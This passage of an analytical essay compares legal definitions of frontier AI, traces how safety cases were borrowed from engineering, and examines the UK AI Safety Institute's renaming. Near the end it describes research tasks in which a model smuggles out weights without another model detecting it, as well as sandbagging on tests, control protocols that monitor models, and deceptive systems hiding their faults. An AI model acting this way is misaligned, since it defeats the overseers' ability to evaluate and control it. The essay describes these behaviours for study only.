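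New York began with a different definition. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 had a $100 million cost condition, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An amendment signed in March 2026 removed both and adopted California's definition nearly word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has adopted the same two thresholds. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so in December 2026 only California's definition is in force.

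These laws now deal with danger in a separate definition of "catastrophic risk", which developers have to assess. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers cases where the model does so by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. It includes most of the dangers on the white paper's list, but not disinformation.

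Under SB 53, only a frontier model can pose a "catastrophic risk", so a model below the threshold poses none in the legal sense, even if it could kill many people. California's legislators evidently saw this gap, because they wrote in the bill's opening findings that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may need further legislation.

The EU AI Act calls its corresponding category general-purpose models "with systemic risk" rather than "frontier" models. The category covers models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by reference to the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can designate a model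 below the threshold. The Act therefore uses a relative definition under another label, and treats computing power as evidence rather than the whole test.

The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a category of "covered frontier model". It has officials develop a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The definition again includes a dangerous capability, but only one kind, and the order gives no figure for computing power. The scheme is voluntary for developers. The order also treats these capabilities as useful, since it encourages the government to give hospitals and local utilities access to such models for their own defence.

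The table compares the tests for membership in each category, leaving aside what the rest of each document covers.

| Definition | Capability | Danger | Generality | Compute | Developer size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, July 2023 | High | Yes | Yes | Only suggested as a proxy | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Above the best existing models | No | Yes | Only "large-scale" | No |
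| UK taskforce, September 2023 | High | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Equal to or above the best existing models | No | Yes | No | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No, defined separately | Yes | Above 10²⁶ operations | Only for the heavier duties |
| EU, systemic risk | Compared with the most advanced models | In the name, but not tested directly | Yes | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | No |
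| US order, June 2026 | Cyber only | Cyber only | Not specified | No | No |

### Two models under seven definitions

Two hypothetical models show how much the choice matters. A small start-up trains Minnow by distillation, using 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Minnow can do many kinds of task, though somewhat less well than the best models. It is poor at hacking but can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. A company with $2 billion in revenue trains Whale on badly chosen data, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Whale also falls short of the best models, and thorough testing finds nothing dangerous in it.

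| Definition | Minnow | Whale |
|---|---|---|
| White paper and UK taskforce | Frontier | Probably frontier before testing, but not after |
| Frontier Model Forum and Bletchley summit | Not frontier | Not frontier |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not frontier | Frontier |
| EU, systemic risk | Outside, unless the Commission designates it | Inside, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
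| US order, June 2026 | Not covered | Not covered |

The white paper and the state laws classify each model in opposite ways. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues specifically include a foundation model that could pose a severe risk in one narrow field, as Minnow does. The relative definitions exclude both models because neither is among the best. The EU can correct each mistake, though designating Minnow might be difficult because its general capabilities are not equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The federal order does not cover Minnow because its danger is biological.

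New York's original text might have classed Minnow as a frontier model if the larger model it learned from was one. The start-up would still have had no duties under the law, because those duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for such models.

Extreme cases like these exaggerate the disagreement. Training with more computing power usually produces a more capable model, and more capable models are more likely to be dangerous, so in practice the definitions overlap a good deal. The amount of overlap changes as the technology does.

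### How the same threshold comes to cover different models

When Biden signed his order in 2023, no model on the market had crossed its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado writes that the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, and cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Sexton, who defines frontier models as the most advanced at a given time, counted seven in May 2026. If the projections hold and the threshold stays the same, the legal category will contain many times more models than the frontier in the everyday sense.

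The models covered by each type of definition change over time. A relative definition always covers a small group, but its members change, and a model that drops out is no less dangerous than it was the year before. A definition based on danger tends to cover more models over time, as CSET foresaw, though Anderljung and colleagues noted that better defences could shrink the group again. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time, but it misses more of the dangerous ones too, because developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing power. Maldonado adds that newer reasoning models use much of their computing power when answering questions, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

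### A loss of the idea, or what makes it enforceable

A compute threshold is a clear loss for anyone who thinks the point of the 2023 definition was danger. Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions built from layers of proxies easily become detached from their purpose. Such definitions also invite gaming, because a developer can avoid the duties by keeping its models below the threshold instead of making them safer. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the thresholds and calls the rules for over-included models a "compliance tax".

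The opposite view is that regulations must be concrete enough to give notice to the people they bind, as Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) explain in *Defining “Frontier AI”*. Before a training run, a developer can estimate the computing power it will need, and others can check the figure, but the developer cannot know whether the finished model will be able to help somebody make a weapon. If a statute copied the white paper's definition word for word, companies and courts would be left arguing over what "could possess" and "sufficient" mean, and a company might escape its duties by not looking for dangers.

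Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the threshold as an option. They listed its advantages, including that it is simple, objective and known before training, and that a developer who can afford that much computing can also afford to comply. It would therefore be unfair to say that legislators imposed 10²⁶ on an idea whose originators would have rejected it.

But in the same appendix, Anderljung and colleagues warned that they expected models below the threshold to become more likely to be dangerous as algorithms improved. They suggested that the threshold could fall over time according to a formula, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. The states adopted the threshold without this formula. The appendix also suggested light requirements on openly releasing models somewhat below the threshold, since others could train them further.

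As a substitute, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Changing the definition would still take a new statute. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These considerations favour another compute threshold. In the EU, the Commission can amend the thresholds without new legislation. But agencies can be slow too. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite estimates that an American agency takes six months to over four years to make a rule.

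The legal-certainty argument justifies using a number, but not leaving it fixed. The white paper's definition was meant to pick out general models that might be severely dangerous, and a computing-power threshold is one way to do that. It was a reasonable way in 2023, because only the largest training runs seemed likely to produce such models. The threshold continues to serve that purpose only if somebody keeps adjusting it or adds a second way to cover models like Minnow. By this standard, the EU's category preserves more of the definition's purpose than the state laws do, although only the state laws use the label.

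### "Frontier AI" as an industrial goal

The European Commission has meanwhile used the label more positively, for models it wants Europe to build. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced a Frontier AI initiative to bring together Europe's leading AI companies and researchers, as part of its strategy for getting industry to use AI. The following February it opened a competition to train a "frontier" model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). One winner would receive up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for a year. The model had to be general-purpose, have a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters, and aim to outperform the state of the art. In June the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, whose model will be openly available and work in all 24 official EU languages.

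Parameter count is another measure of the frontier, and it doesn't match the legal ones. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model that used all 400 billion parameters for every token, and trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It would qualify as a frontier model in the Commission's competition and be presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act, but it would not be a frontier model in California. The competition also encourages designs that use only some of their parameters at a time, which need less computation and could fall below both legal thresholds.

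The Commission's announcement of the competition doesn't mention dangerous capabilities. The competition addresses risk indirectly, by requiring entrants to commit to complying with the AI Act, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *Frontier AI Initiative (2026)*, lists governance, research and infrastructure among the initiative's concerns. But when the Commission's AI Office published the views of more than 100 experts on frontier AI in July 2026, the subject was "competitiveness, sovereignty and security". The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises their advice on computing infrastructure, energy, capital, talent and access to foreign models, but doesn't discuss how a frontier model might affect public safety.

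The Commission uses "frontier" much as the Chinese minister did in 2018, for work at the leading edge that a country would like to be good at. It plainly doesn't mean a model that could severely threaten public safety, as the 2023 white paper does, because the EU is offering public supercomputers to build a frontier model and intends to let anyone download it. The Commission addresses that danger under another name, by enforcing the AI Act's rules on "systemic risk". Its use of "frontier" may owe nothing to the white paper, in which case it has merely used the same word without altering the researchers' idea. Counting mentions of "frontier AI" in EU documents could therefore overstate the paper's influence, because the EU's industrial programme might have had the same name if nobody had written the paper.

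## Safety cases and the parts left behind in borrowing

Engineers had used safety cases for decades before AI researchers adopted the term, so it is possible to check what the researchers kept, changed and left out. "Frontier AI", by contrast, had no settled meaning before 2023, so its users could define it themselves.

Dolowitz and Marsh, as Stone describes their scheme, identify three faults that make a borrowed policy more likely to fail. A transfer is incomplete when it leaves behind something that the original's success depended on. It is uninformed when the borrower knows too little about how well the policy works in its original setting, and why. It is inappropriate when the two settings differ so much that the same policy has different results.

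Suppose a hospital copies an airline's pre-flight checklist. The transfer is uninformed if nobody asked the pilots why the list works. It is incomplete if the hospital copies the list but omits the rule that any crew member can halt the departure. It is inappropriate if the hospital imposes the list on emergency patients who can't wait for it. One borrowing can have all three faults. It can be hard to establish that a missing feature caused the original success.

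Britain's Child Support Agency shows how hard it is to tell whether a borrowed policy failed because a part was left behind. The government announced the agency in 1990 and took key elements from the American system for making absent parents pay maintenance. The agency had problems from its start in 1993, and two successive governments spent considerable legislative time trying to fix it. Dolowitz (2001), in *The British Child Support Agency*, attributes many of the problems to the borrowing, but calls this only a partial explanation. A new agency can also fail because of poor management or bad software.

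### How a safety case works in engineering

The safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Developers traditionally showed that a machine was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that rules didn't encourage developers to think through the dangers of their own systems (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Regulators in nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals now commonly have to approve a safety case before they grant a licence.

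The work starts with hazards, which are potential sources of harm, such as a fuel line next to a hot pipe. A hazard's risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers first try to remove the hazard, perhaps by moving the pipe. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, for example with insulation or a fire extinguisher. They log each hazard and what they have done about it. Some risk always remains, and British practice requires it to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible must take a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

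The argument then connects this work to an overall claim, for instance that the aircraft is acceptably safe for patrol flights. Engineers break the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for test results, calculations or records to support it. Many draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. They also state the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

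Someone other than the writer has to challenge a safety case. In the nuclear industry, the regulator often comments on early drafts. The developer should start the case while designing the system and keep it up to date until the system is retired, because new uses, modifications and wear can invalidate the original reasoning.

A small example shows why evidence needs an argument. A school wants 100 children to cross an old wooden footbridge together on sports day. The caretaker reports that 40 adults stood on it last summer and nothing happened. At 75 kg each, they weighed 3,000 kg. The report is true, but it supports the claim that the bridge is safe for sports day only if the children weigh no more than the adults did, put no more strain on the bridge by moving, and cross wood that is still as strong. At 35 kg each, the children weigh 3,500 kg, so the first condition is false. Anyone who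 writes out the argument will notice this, but someone who reads only the caretaker's report may be wrongly reassured.

### From engineering into AI research

In 2023 and early 2024, several proposals called on AI developers to provide evidence that their systems were safe, but left unclear what that evidence should look like. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues tried to fill this gap in *Safety Cases* (March 2024). They defined a safety case as a rationale that a set of AI systems, deployed in a specific setting, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the whole period of use.

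They borrowed a good deal from engineering. They modelled their six-step method on techniques that engineers use to work out how the parts of a machine could fail. A developer describes the whole system and its proposed deployment, lists the unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, assesses each part, and then assesses how the parts could cause harm together. They also took a principle from aviation, that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it must be.

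One kind of argument they described, the inability argument, claims that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it. They compared this to an infant who won't steal a diamond, however badly the owner guards it, because the infant can't walk.

Testing directly whether a model can help terrorists develop a biological weapon would be dangerous, so developers use a safer substitute. One of Clymer and colleagues' examples is a set of questions about developing such weapons, with a score above 50% as the warning sign. Suppose a model scores 30%. To conclude from this score that terrorists could not use the model to develop a weapon, the developer has to defend several more claims:

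- A model that can't answer the questions can't help develop the weapon either.
- The model still fails after the developer has trained it on correct answers, which matters because models can have abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal.
- This training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
- The model will remain incapable while it is in use, even if it learns or users modify it.
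- The testers were about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to misuse it.

Any of these claims could be false while the score stays at 30%. Clymer and colleagues admitted that researchers didn't have a good understanding of when the third claim holds. They recommended a margin of safety, which a developer can show by testing the model on easier versions of the task and finding that it fails those too. They also expected inability arguments to work only for a limited time, because a system that could automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

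That October, Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published an account that follows engineering practice more closely. They described a safety case as a "living document" that a developer starts during design and training. An early sketch can show gaps in the argument and which safeguards to build into the model. After release, the developer should check the claims against experience. For example, if the case assumes that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should track the actual share.

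In the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. No set of exam questions could show this directly, so Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use broader objectives, or substitutes such as a limit on dangerous capabilities. They did not claim that their own sketch would be enough for a real system.

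The British government's institute, AISI, also took up the idea in 2024. It quoted the definition from a Ministry of Defence standard and announced research on "safety case sketches", focused on risks from autonomous AI and loss of control. The sketches were to set out the arguments and evidence for particular safety methods, with guesses where the science was missing. AISI considered full safety cases for much more advanced models impossible at that point.

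The table compares this research with engineering practice.

| Part of engineering practice | What happened to it in the AI research of 2024 |
|---|---|
| An argument from evidence to a claim about outcomes | Kept |
| The developer has to show that the system is safe | Kept |
| A stated scope | Kept, but often very broad, because the public can use a general-purpose model for almost anything |
| Hazard analysis | Changed: mostly limited to catastrophes, and centred on what a model is capable of |
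| Independent challenge | Kept as a recommendation |
| Upkeep after release | Kept as a recommendation |
| Work on the case from the design stage | Clymer and colleagues set it aside; Buhl and colleagues outlined it |
| A regulator who must approve the case | Changed from a legal requirement to one option among several |

### From research into company policies and international reports

Companies began promising safety cases at about the same time. According to AISI, Anthropic's 2024 sketch of its rules for highly capable models included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind listed a "safety case with red team validation" among its safeguards. A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail. "Affirmative case" is a different label for much the same idea as a safety case.

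These promises kept the principle that the developer must argue for safety, and DeepMind's wording also kept a form of challenge. But they changed what triggers a safety case. A nuclear operator needs one because it runs a nuclear plant, while the companies tied theirs to models that reach a high level of capability. The largest omission was an outside authority that could refuse permission, which was missing because the commitments were voluntary.

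Buhl and colleagues had suggested ways for governments to supply such an authority. A regulator could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases for information only, and add enforcement powers if the risks turned out to be serious. It could also use safety cases to check whether companies meet a general legal duty to manage risk, such as the one in the EU. This would leave the choice of safety methods to the developers, who know most about their systems. But reviewers would have to rely on their own judgement, and a regulator that depends on companies for information may grow too close to them.

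Two international documents, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities and the International AI Safety Report, also adopted the term. Feakins and colleagues note that both define safety cases by citing the 2024 papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Readers of these reports therefore learn about an engineering practice from AI researchers' descriptions of it, and are unlikely to learn about anything the researchers left out.

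Feakins and colleagues suspect that this has already caused a misunderstanding. In 2025 a group of AI researchers wrote that, under British military standards from 1997, an evaluation only needs to confirm a single compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence has extensive guidance on managing equipment throughout its life, and that evaluation never stops at release. They say they can't tell whether the error came from the AI literature or from a misreading of the military standard.

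### A critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues work at the University of York, long a centre of research on safety cases. They know the field well, though they also stand to benefit if AI researchers use its methods. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. Clymer and colleagues say that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions", and add that others could adapt the framework to decisions about training.

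Feakins and colleagues think safety testing should not be separated from design. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. The engineers also test it, for instance by simulating a bird strike, but the test is only one step in the argument that the engine is safe. When an AI safety case relies on tests at the end, the argument is that the developer looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues think no other safety-critical industry would accept that argument.

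Feakins and colleagues give examples of what a fuller case would cover. A developer worried about biological or chemical weapons could remove dangerous material from the training data. Before anyone builds a new type of model, managers could consider whether its reasoning would be harder for people to follow. Later work from the UK institute discusses development, but Feakins and colleagues object that it proposes a separate safety case for each stage, such as initial training, so a problem that arises between stages could go unnoticed.

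They also complain that, in one template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The research as a whole does not share this fault, since Clymer and colleagues spell out the intermediate claims for inability arguments at length.

Both 2024 papers justify using safety cases for AI by their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues' most general point in reply is that this justification works only if the methods that made safety cases useful there are adopted along with the name. If no relevant methods carry over, AI researchers may still have a reasonable way of presenting evidence at deployment, but they should call it something else.

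The logic is sound, but it depends on an extreme condition. The AI research adopted several relevant methods from other industries, so citing those industries gives it some support, though less than it seems to. Citing them also assumes that safety cases work well there. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence for this, although most practitioners believe it.

AI researchers can reply that the field was new and that they never presented their work as finished. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK institute, states that nobody can yet write "full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI. It lists open problems, including how to word the main claim, which notation to use and how to measure confidence in an argument. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the earlier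 stages of development. Part of the critique is therefore about emphasis, because the 2024 papers mention the missing parts but give little detail on how to carry them out.

AI also lacks the settled models of hazards that engineers have for older technologies. An engineer can explain why a fuel leak near a hot pipe causes a fire and which design would prevent it, but developers cannot yet explain an AI model's behaviour in comparable detail, so they often have little to rely on except tests. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this, as they expect many quantitative engineering methods to work poorly for AI and describe their own worked example, which covers weapons-related capabilities and deceptive behaviour, as basic.

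This reply explains why AI safety cases rely so heavily on testing, but it doesn't make them more convincing. If developers can't argue from design as aircraft engineers do, their safety cases don't deserve the confidence people place in those for aircraft.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, rejects the format for a different reason. He argued in 2025 that writing a safety case harms researchers' thinking because it sets them the task of showing that a model is safe. He would rather have companies collect evidence and publish reports on risk. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt has rediscovered an old debate in their field. They are right, but this doesn't refute his objection, because engineers have written safety cases with exactly this fault.

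### A safety case that missed the fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A Ministry of Defence team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

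The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how it went wrong. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. The ministry signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. About 40% of the risks were still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The document did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel was close to great heat.

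The people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Greenblatt fears this habit of mind. It also resembles an argument from testing, in that people treated the safety case as paperwork because the aircraft had not yet exploded.

Haddon-Cave's criticism extended beyond the Nimrod. He listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and audits that checked the process but not the substance. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints years earlier in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground.

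Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases "invaluable" if used properly. He wanted the armed forces to write short, clear ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also proposed the name "risk case", so that writers would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. In his December statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. However, Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

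The term "risk case" reappeared in AI research with a different meaning. Clymer and colleagues cite Haddon-Cave but recommend putting an AI system "on trial" by having outside experts write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Regulators would hear both sides and could pay for the experts' work. The International AI Safety Report cites this recommendation. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases.

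The objection is historically correct, but it is a weak criticism of the proposal because the altered version may well be better than the original. A separate team assigned to look for faults has a reason to find them, which a new title alone wouldn't give anyone. Such a team would also address a weakness that the York engineer Tim Kelly had noticed in his own field, where projects often had people who could build a safety case but lacked people who could challenge one.

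The Nimrod safety case complicates judging AI safety cases by counting the parts they kept. On paper, it had an argument, a list of hazards and an independent adviser. An evaluator who ticked off these parts would have rated it highly, although nobody had searched for hazards with any care. An evaluator could similarly overrate a company that names a red team but gives it too little time or ignores its findings.

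It also supports the complaint about development, because the ministry commissioned the safety case decades after designers had put fuel close to hot pipes, when the easiest time to move them had long passed. Haddon-Cave agreed with York researchers that reconstructing the safety case an old system should have had is counterproductive, and that the effort should go into finding its present hazards. But he also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss even that late.

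Late safety cases can therefore still work, at least for aircraft. A competent inspector can look inside a finished Nimrod and see a fuel line beside a hot pipe. When the 2024 papers came out, nobody could inspect a finished AI model this way, and Buhl and colleagues pointed out that even developers did not understand their systems that well. Records of the training data, the design choices and the problems that came up during development may then be some of the best evidence a reviewer can get. If so, the part of the safety case that AI researchers developed least matters more for AI than for aviation.

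## The UK institute's change from AI safety to AI security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The responsible minister said the work would stay the same, so the government may have changed only the label. AI researchers, by contrast, took the name of the safety case and only part of the practice behind it.

The institute's change of name is relabelling, and a new name is weak evidence about an organisation's work. A minister may rename an organisation to announce a change in what it does, to help it carry on the same work in a less friendly political climate, or just to have something to announce. An unchanged name is no better as evidence, because an organisation can drop half its work without changing its name.

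The institute had already changed its name twice, from Foundation Model Taskforce to Frontier AI Taskforce to AI Safety Institute. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter article by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, said that its purpose under all three names was to evaluate, discuss and mitigate AI risks. It kept the initials AISI when it became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

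### Safety and security

Engineers generally use "safety" for protection against accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for protection against deliberate harm. A level-crossing barrier that sticks is a safety problem, while a barrier that fails because somebody cut its cable is a security problem. The two need different precautions because a saboteur, unlike a mechanical fault, looks for ways around them.

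The same distinction applies to much of AI. A chatbot that invents a drug dose for an honest patient is a safety problem, while one that helps a terrorist grow a pathogen is a security problem.

Loss of control is harder to classify as safety or security. It is a safety problem because it would begin with behaviour that nobody intended. But a system that deceived its operators and adapted to their attempts to stop it would act much like an intruder, and defenders could use many of the methods they use against human attackers. A security institute can therefore study loss of control without stretching the meaning of "security" very far.

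A biased model, such as one that gives women worse career advice than men, also behaves in a way nobody intended, but no attacker is involved and the model does not resemble one. Whether bias counts as "safety" depends on who is using the term. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* treated safety as the wider term, covering misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. People who work on catastrophic risk often use "AI safety" more narrowly.

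### From the founding remit to the announcement in Munich

The founding remit was broad. In UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. They listed four areas that its early tests would probably cover:

- capabilities that help people do harm, such as cybercrime, biological and chemical science, and large-scale disinformation
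- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards on AI systems
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself

At the launch, the government promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, BusinessCloud reported. The institute's scope included both safety and security from the start, according to its founding paper.

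Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also get a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. The team's tasks would include finding ways to stop abusers using AI to make sexual images of children.

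In the same release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and his department said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Both statements can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on those subjects before. Kyle took that position ten days later in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), which said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

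This is believable for freedom of speech, which was not among the four areas of 2023, but hard to accept for bias. The government had named biased outputs and systemic discrimination as early priorities for testing, and had suggested techniques for analysing training data for bias as a possible research project. In a progress report from early 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would join as research director to lead its work on societal impacts. The appointment shows that the institute took societal impacts seriously, although it doesn't show how much of that work concerned bias.

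### Five records before and after

The name and the minister's assurance are weak evidence of whether the institute's work changed. A better test is to compare what it was supposed to do, and what it did, before and after February 2025. Five kinds of record allow a partial comparison: its official remit, its research agenda, its teams, its money and staff, and its publications.

The institute's official mission has hardly changed. Its current official page, the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, describes the mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Shorter descriptions of the remit have become narrower. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory powers, the minister, Lloyd (2025), listed its subjects in *AI Security Institute* as cyber and chemical-biological risks,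 criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems, but did not mention effects on society.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, has no strand on bias, discrimination or privacy, but it goes well beyond what most people would call security. The strand on human influence covers how AI systems manipulate people, including through one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots. The topics in the societal resilience strand, which was new in 2025, include overreliance on AI, disruption to the labour market, instability when many AI agents interact, and the mass spread of AI-generated content. Cyber misuse is one of six risk areas in the agenda, so TechRadar's "pivot to cybersecurity" describes it poorly.

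A surprising amount of the agenda concerns loss of control. One team tests whether models have the abilities needed to escape human control. It built a set of 50 tasks on the skills involved in self-replication. In one task, a model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting it. The team also studies "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test so that its testers underestimate it.

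Two further teams look for solutions. The control team assumes that a model may be trying to do harm and looks for ways to prevent it, for instance by having other models monitor its actions. It draws on traditional security, which was designed for human threats. The alignment team tries to ensure that systems don't attempt harm, and begins with honesty because a deceptive system could hide its other faults. It looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, proofs that a system will have a property such as honesty if its training runs to completion. Researchers then need experiments to show that real training gets close enough to completion for the proof to apply. The stated aim is for such methods to work even for superintelligent systems.

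In the 2023 paper, ministers promised tests for loss of control and "foundational" research on safety, but they did not name alignment among their examples of that research. By the standards of researchers who worry about catastrophe, the institute's published programme therefore included more safety work after its name changed from safety to security. Some of this increase would probably have happened anyway as the institute grew and models improved.

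The institute's staffing was consistent with its agenda. It added the criminal misuse team that Kyle had promised, and Summerfield remained research director after the renaming. Some senior people came from the security services. Adam Beaumont, who was the institute's interim director for a time, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But the 2023 taskforce already had national security specialists on its advisory board.

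The institute's funding and staff have grown. In early 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. After the renaming, the AI Security Institute reported that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and could mobilise over £15 million in research grants. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). These figures are good evidence that the new name was not a step towards closing the institute. None of them is broken down by team, so they can't be used to judge the balance between subjects.

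The AI Security Institute's publications also cover both kinds of risk. In 2026 its home page featured a study of how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*. It also featured a comparison of models' hacking abilities, which found the best openly downloadable models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is the clearest document on loss of control. The institute's directors wrote to Burnham at the end of November 2026, almost two years after the renaming, to warn him about safety in the engineer's sense. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, a conclusion Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee. They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations,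 according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

However, the institute's publications reflect some parts of its work better than others. It says that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, and its agenda gives no details of its work on biology and chemistry. Tests of weapons knowledge are harder to publish than proofs about honesty, so counting papers by subject would probably overestimate the share of its work that is on alignment.

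The table sets the remit of 2023 against the records since February 2025.

| Subject | In the 2023 remit | Since the renaming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | A priority for early tests | Ministers excluded it as a focus, and no strand covers it | Dropped |
| Privacy harms | A priority for early tests | No strand covers them | Apparently dropped |
| Misinformation and democracy | A priority for early tests | Studied through persuasion and the spread of AI-generated content | Partly kept |
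| Manipulation and psychological effects | A priority for early tests | A strand on human influence | Kept |
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | A priority for early tests | Separate research strands | Kept |
| Safeguards | A priority for early tests | A team that tries to break and improve them | Kept |
| Loss of control | A priority for early tests | Teams on autonomous systems, control and alignment | Kept and enlarged |
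| Crime such as fraud and child sexual abuse | Only cybercrime named | A criminal misuse team | Added |
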